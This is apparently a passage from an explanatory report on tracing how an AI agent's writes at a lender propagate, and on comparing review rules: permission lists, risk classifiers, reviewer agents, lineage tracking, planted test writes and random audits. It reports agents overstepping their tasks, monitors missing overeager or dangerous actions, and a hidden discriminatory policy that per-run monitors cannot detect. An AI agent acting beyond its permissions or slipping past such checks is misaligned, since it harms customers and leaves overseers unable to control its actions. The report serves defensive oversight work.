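A saved answer can depend on rows it doesn't contain. For this reason, Zhang calls it unsound to use a simpler test that only checks whether a correction touched any row in the answer. Suppose the agent saves a list of accounts with a combined income below $7,000 a month, and the lender offers those customers a hardship plan. Customer 48213's account isn't on the list because its recorded income is $34,800. A correction changes that income to $6,000, so the account now belongs on the list. But the simpler test would leave the list marked fresh because the corrected row isn't in it, and the customer would never get the offer.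 The test can fail in the same way for counts and for searches that found nothing.

To be safe, the lender has to treat the list as depending on every income the query searched, so a change to any of them may make the list stale. This is a minor nuisance for a query that takes a second to rerun, but a bigger one for thousands of summaries that each need a new call to a language model.

Most of those refreshes may be unnecessary. Chae and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong after the correction. They explain this with a "certificate", a subset of the inputs that guarantees the conclusion. While customer 48213's recorded income is $32,000, account A's limit is $20,000 whatever the other holder earns. Her income is a certificate for the limit, so a correction to the other holder's income doesn't require a repair. Once someone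 corrects her income, the lender has to recalculate the limit from both incomes and record a new certificate.

Chae and colleagues also asked a language model to record only the memories that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the model's graph included about half of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact, but 95% to 100% of those that needed repair. A random graph with the same number of links included about two-thirds of those needing repair. The selective graphs reduced the number of conclusions that had to be worked out again by 44% to 57%.

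These savings came from tests with simple logical rules, in which one input often makes another irrelevant. On a public benchmark where the agent had to look up one fact to find the next, almost every link mattered, so there was little to save. Without the cap, there would be little to save for account A's limit either, because every holder's income would change it.

### What repair can't undo

*Always-On Agents* distinguishes undoing a change to an agent's own records from undoing an effect outside them, such as a payment. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method for correcting the agent's own records that traces a faulty memory to the claims and actions that followed, checks which have independent support, and replays only selected steps. The method can't undo irreversible outside effects. It can safely rerun a tool with outside effects only if someone can reset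 the tool or has prepared a compensating action.

Retro compensates modestly by emailing users the difference between what their screens showed and what they should have shown. The lender could send a correction after a wrong final demand, or agree on a repayment schedule for the $3,000 over account A's limit. Warp can't undo a disclosure of private data, but it can help identify the affected users.

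Correcting a record also doesn't reverse a decision a person has already made. If a loan officer refused an application after reading a false note, the applicant may since have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The late alert should go to someone with the authority to reopen the case and offer a remedy. That person needs to see the note as it stood on the day of the refusal.

Other companies may also hold copies. In *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich describe a system that passes repairs between connected services, even when some are unavailable. Someone would still have to call a debt-collection agency that works from emailed spreadsheets.

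A language model's step is hard to repeat exactly. Zhang cites a report in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, and notes that companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Investigators therefore have to rely on the logged output. When *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier point, it restores the model's outputs and the tools' results from the log instead of generating them again.

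The log doesn't contain the model's answer to an input it never received, so after the lender corrects an income, the agent has to write a new summary of the customer's finances. If the new summary recommends a different loan, the correction may be the reason, or the model's output may have varied by chance. Running the model several times on both incomes would help tell these apart, and a person should decide the cases that remain unclear.

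### How deleted logs limit later tracing

Retro deletes old logs when it needs space, and it can't directly undo an intrusion whose logs it has deleted. Kim and colleagues call the period from which it can still repair intrusions the recovery "horizon". At 4 GB of logs a day, a 2 TB disk holds more than a year of logs.

How far back the lender can go depends on several records, which it may keep for different lengths of time. Suppose it keeps old row versions for seven days, call recordings and transcripts for 90 days, and the agent's log for two years. If a missed payment reveals after five months that the income was wrong, the lender can still find the write and the jobs that used it. But it will have deleted the old income and the record of what the customer said, so it would have to ask her what she earned in December.

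Lineage can help the lender decide which transcripts to keep. Before the lender deletes one, the tracker can check whether a credit limit still in force depends on it. If so, the lender could keep that transcript for the life of the debt, while deleting the thousands that affected nothing important.

Privacy rules may still require the lender to erase a customer's data sooner. Zhang recommends recording the deletion, so that anything derived from the data becomes undecidable instead of wrong without anyone noticing. The lender's graph can show which reports, memories and models were derived from the deleted data, provided the lender may keep the edges after deleting the values. For each one still in use, the lender has to recalculate the result from the data it still holds or ask a person whether to keep relying on it.

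## Test whether lineage picks the right actions better than simpler rules

The lender could build everything described so far and still stop fewer bad writes than a simpler rule would. If the tracker flags 90% of the bad writes that matter and reviewers reject 70% of the flagged writes, the lender stops 63% of them overall. If its reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, it would stop about 12%. A fair test must therefore follow each bad write through to the reviewer's decision.

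Flagging an action for review does not always stop it. In one group in Yan's study of everyday users, a language model chose which actions to send to a person. It sent all seven actions that went beyond the task, but people approved them 46% of the time.

### The rival rules in current products

The simplest alternative to lineage is a rule based on the type of action. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, and sends shell commands and web requests to a classifier. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to OpenAI's documentation, review starts when a command needs to leave the sandbox, when the agent tries to edit a file outside the permitted folders, or when a connected tool is labeled as requiring approval.

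These rules are easy to run and predictable, but the lender's agent uses one tool, `update_customer`, to change both phone numbers and incomes, so a rule based on the tool would flag both kinds of change or neither. The labels can also be wrong. Yan had a language model label tools by the consequences in their descriptions, then simulated users who banned one type of action. Filtering by these labels let through 14% of the tools of the banned type and blocked 4% of the others.

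Permission lists name what an agent may do or touch. Claude Code checks a user's "deny" and "ask" rules before its classifier runs, and Anthropic's documentation explains how a company can list the code repositories and web domains it trusts. But people write loose lists. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked 40% of the actions outside the task, while people who judged every action blocked 60%.

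A language model can instead rate each action's risk. Claude Code's auto mode works this way and is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic reported that an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

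*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same classifier on requests with a deliberately unclear target or scope and found a much higher miss rate, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary source, reports a miss rate of 81%, or 115 of 142 actions that needed blocking. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the test used hard cases, but a lender's unclear requests may resemble those cases more than the ones behind Anthropic's figure.

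OpenAI's version uses a second agent to review actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the second agent reviewed the other 720. It denied seven, and three of those ended with a question to the user. On invented test cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. But it doesn't review actions the sandbox already allows, so if the lender put `update_customer` on the allowed list, nobody would review a change of income.

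Agents can also ask for help themselves. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measured how many of an agent's questions were relevant and how many of the real gaps in a task it asked about. No model scored consistently high on both. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026).

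Random sampling selects actions regardless of what they look like, so it can find errors that nobody expected. Leading AI companies don't appear to rely on it much. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Because those 50 come from flagged cases, reviewing them can't reveal what the monitors missed.

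### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to compare these simpler rules directly with a rule that traces writes forward to consequential records. Even an indirect comparison is difficult to make from public documents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly described where a system stops for a check.

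The closest experiment is in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which tests a command-line tool for agents that records which files and websites each command reads. The tool asks for approval if untrusted data could affect a protected file or cause private data to be sent out. The researchers compared it with three sandboxes and with a simpler tracker that treated every command's output as both untrusted and private. Each method had to request approval for any action it couldn't guarantee was safe.

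| Method | Approvals per completed office task | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed command-line task | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 6.7 | 96.1% | 9.7 | 77.5% |
| Standard sandbox | 5.7 | 76.5% | 10.0 | 64.4% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% |
| Simpler tracker | 1.8 | 60.8% | 9.4 | 67.8% |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 88.2% | 0.4 | 67.8% |

On the command-line tasks, the two trackers completed the same share, but Flowsh needed less than a twentieth as many approvals. This is good evidence that finer tracking can reduce over-flagging, but weaker evidence that it would reduce the lender's approvals as much. In the completed office tasks, all of Flowsh's approval requests came from tasks that mixed untrusted and private data, at about 2.5 per task, and a customer-service agent handles that mixture constantly.

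The comparison also left out a model that rates risk, the lender's most serious alternative. The approver in the experiment was a program that never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether Flowsh's information would help people decide. Flowsh made tasks take 17% to 34% longer. It tracks where a command's inputs came from but not which credit limits later depend on the command's output.

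*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does include model reviewers. Its system, Caper, runs each shell command on a disposable copy of the workspace and shows another model what changed. The main test had 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
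|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| CARE, a rule-based checker | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with effects it predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The reviewer model could distinguish most dangerous commands from their harmless twins when it was shown the observed effects. Without them, making it stricter mostly led it to block more of both. This supports the lender's what-if test, which also compares outcomes with and without a write. But Wu and colleagues ran each task once and looked only at immediate effects on one computer, so Caper's report would not include a credit limit that changes overnight or a letter sent on Friday.

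### Plant writes with known effects

The lender can run the missing comparison itself by creating fictional customers in its live systems and having the agent's tools write to their records. It pairs each consequential write with a similar one that is safe. For example, it raises two fictional customers' incomes by the same amount, but one has a credit limit that will rise as a result and the other has only a fixed loan. A block at the last step stops any real letter or payment and keeps the fictional customers out of reports to credit agencies.

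The answer key has to come from outside the lineage graph, because any edge missing from the graph would also be missing from a key built from it. Engineers can give a fictional customer an address on an invented street and search outgoing letters for that address. Calculated values don't carry such a marker, so for those the engineers run the jobs on a copy of the data, once with the write and once without, and compare the results. These tests cover whole paths, including the analyst's spreadsheet, while DataTrace's audit covers single edges.

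Every rule then judges the same stream of real and planted writes, and the software records each verdict without acting on it.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted consequential writes that the rule flags |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe twins that it flags |
| Unknown rate | Share of planted writes for which it returns "unknown" |
| Delay | Time from write to verdict, and whether the verdict comes before the nightly job |
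| Reviewer hours | Real writes flagged per day, times minutes per review, plus time spent tracing unknowns |

The catch rate matters because a rule can be right every time it escalates a case to a person and still miss most errors. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent got 21 of 60 cases wrong. The researchers afterwards applied an escalation rule that sent two cases to people. Both were errors, but the rule missed the other 19.

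The test should count "unknown" verdicts separately. Suppose a tracker flags 240 of 300 consequential writes, passes 20 and returns "unknown" for 40. Its catch rate is 80% if the lender lets the unknowns through and 93% if it holds them. Each rule should also get the same number of reviews, since a rule that flags everything catches everything. If reviewers can check 40 writes a day, each rule would rank the day's 10,000 writes and submit its top 40. Random sampling would catch 0.4% of the consequential writes on average, so any other rule should catch more than that.

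The lender can use the test cases it already gives reviewers to measure how well they catch errors, a method that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends. Each rule would need its own trial period, because the share of errors in the queue may differ between rules, and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect).

### What a clean result proves

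Suppose the tracker catches all 300 planted consequential writes. If its true miss rate is *p* and the writes are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit of 3.7% for an agent that leaked nothing in 80 runs.

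The hard part is making the test writes independent. If all 300 writes change an income and follow the same jobs to the same credit limit, the test has checked one path 300 times. Spreading them over 15 paths, with 20 writes on each, is better, but the tracker would still miss all 20 writes on a path with a missing edge. If the lender picked those 15 paths at random and the tracker caught every write, up to 18% of all paths could still be broken. Testing more paths is usually better than repeating the same ones.

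To compare two rules, the lender should look at the writes on which they disagree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends such item-by-item comparisons because they leave less uncertainty than comparing two separate averages. Suppose lineage catches 30 planted writes that a model reviewer misses, and the model catches 12 that lineage misses. If the rules were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The 12 are worth reading one by one, because they show what kinds of writes the lender would miss if it dropped the model.

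### Errors that one rule catches and others miss

Lineage can connect a write to a distant effect, but it can't establish whether the value is wrong. A content check compares the value with its source, so it can find the extra zero in an income recorded as $32,000, but it can't show that the income affects a credit limit.

| Error at the lender | Rule most likely to catch it | Why others may miss it |
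|---|---|---|
| Agent types $32,000 instead of $3,200 | Content check | Lineage also flags a correct raise |
| Correct-looking field turns off a fraud check | Lineage | The value and the tool both look ordinary |
| Agent deletes the customer table | Rule by action type | Other checks may finish too late |
| Agent requests a higher limit that nobody asked for | Model that compares the action with the request | Every value may be accurate |
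| Customer's words are unclear | Agent's request for help | The written value may match one reading of the transcript |
| Wrong address reaches a letter through an unrecorded spreadsheet | Random audit | The graph has no path to the letter |

Some errors can't be found by checking one write at a time. Suppose the agent offers harsher repayment plans to customers whose notes mention an illness, although it isn't allowed to use that information. Each plan is one the lender normally offers. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time can't detect this kind of violation without raising false alarms. They asked nine models to judge a scheduling agent whose choice of meeting time depended on a private reason. When the models judged one step at a time, eight never blocked the agent. When they saw two runs side by side, eight flagged every pair and the ninth flagged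 17 of 30.

Lineage wouldn't help the lender tell fair plans from unfair ones. Under the safe rule, the note about the illness counts as a source of every plan the agent writes after reading it, so the tracker would flag them all. The lender would have to run the agent on two copies of a file that differ only in the note, then compare the plans.

### Combine the rules

Current products already use several rules in sequence. Claude Code, for example, applies fixed rules, then a classifier, and returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The lender could likewise start with its fixed list of actions that always need a person, then use lineage and a content check to rank the rest.

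In the formula for expected gain, lineage estimates the chance of influence and the content check updates the chance of error. Suppose 2% of writes are wrong, and the content check flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. A flagged write then has a 27% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one about 0.2%. The other figures in this table are the same as before, including the $2 cost of a review.

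| Agent write | Content check | Expected gain from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income that changes a credit limit | Flags it | $376 | Review first |
| Income that changes a credit limit | Passes it | $3.00 | Review if there is time |
| Call note, no loan application pending | Flags it | $11.28 | Review |
| Call note, no loan application pending | Passes it | $0.09 | Let through |
| Phone number used only for calls | Flags it | $1.88 | Let through |

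On its own, the content check would flag about 670 writes a day, which would take 22 hours to review. Requiring both checks to flag a write would miss the incorrect call note, because the lineage check estimates only a 3% chance that the note affects a loan. Multiplying the two checks' estimates avoids both problems if the estimates are accurate. If the content check uses the same language model as the agent, it may misread a transcript in the same way, so the lender should measure the check's error rates with planted writes too.

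### Audit what nobody flagged

Planted writes test only the paths that somebody thought of. To find the others, the lender has to randomly sample real writes that no rule flagged, trace them by hand and compare each value with its source. The lender can use this sample to estimate both the tracker's misses and the agent's errors.

An audit of unflagged writes can find nothing consequential even when the tracker misses most of the consequential writes. If the tracker flags 40 of the day's 10,000 writes, 9,960 go unflagged. When an audit of 300 of those finds nothing consequential, the true rate could still be 1%, or about 100 missed writes a day. The tracker could therefore be catching only 40 of 140 consequential writes.

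Even so, an audit of that size would probably have found the missing link between postal addresses and collection letters. That gap hid 60 consequential writes a day, and a random sample of 300 has an 84% chance of including at least one. At 20 audits a day, the sample would take 15 working days to check. Tracing each write might take ten minutes, so the audits would add more than three hours a day to the 80 minutes that reviewers spend on flagged writes.

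The lender can get more from those hours by sampling some groups more heavily, such as fields that people export or that a new job has begun to read. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* shows why this helps. If 2% of items are defective, a sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The lender then needs to weight each group's result by the group's size. Suppose each day's unflagged writes consist of 960 address changes and 9,000 others, and the lender audits 150 from each group. It finds nine consequential writes among the address changes and none among the others. Applying the overall rate of 3% to all 9,960 writes would suggest about 300 misses a day. Weighting by group size gives 6% of 960, or about 58. The number of misses among the other writes is more uncertain, because a sample of 150 could contain none even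 if the true rate were 2%, or about 180 misses a day.

Once the engineers add the missing edge, the lender should sample address changes again to confirm the repair. Older audits stop being evidence about a path when a job, prompt or use of the data changes, so the estimate should use only samples taken since the last such change. The lender can start a new group at a high audit rate and lower it as clean results build up.
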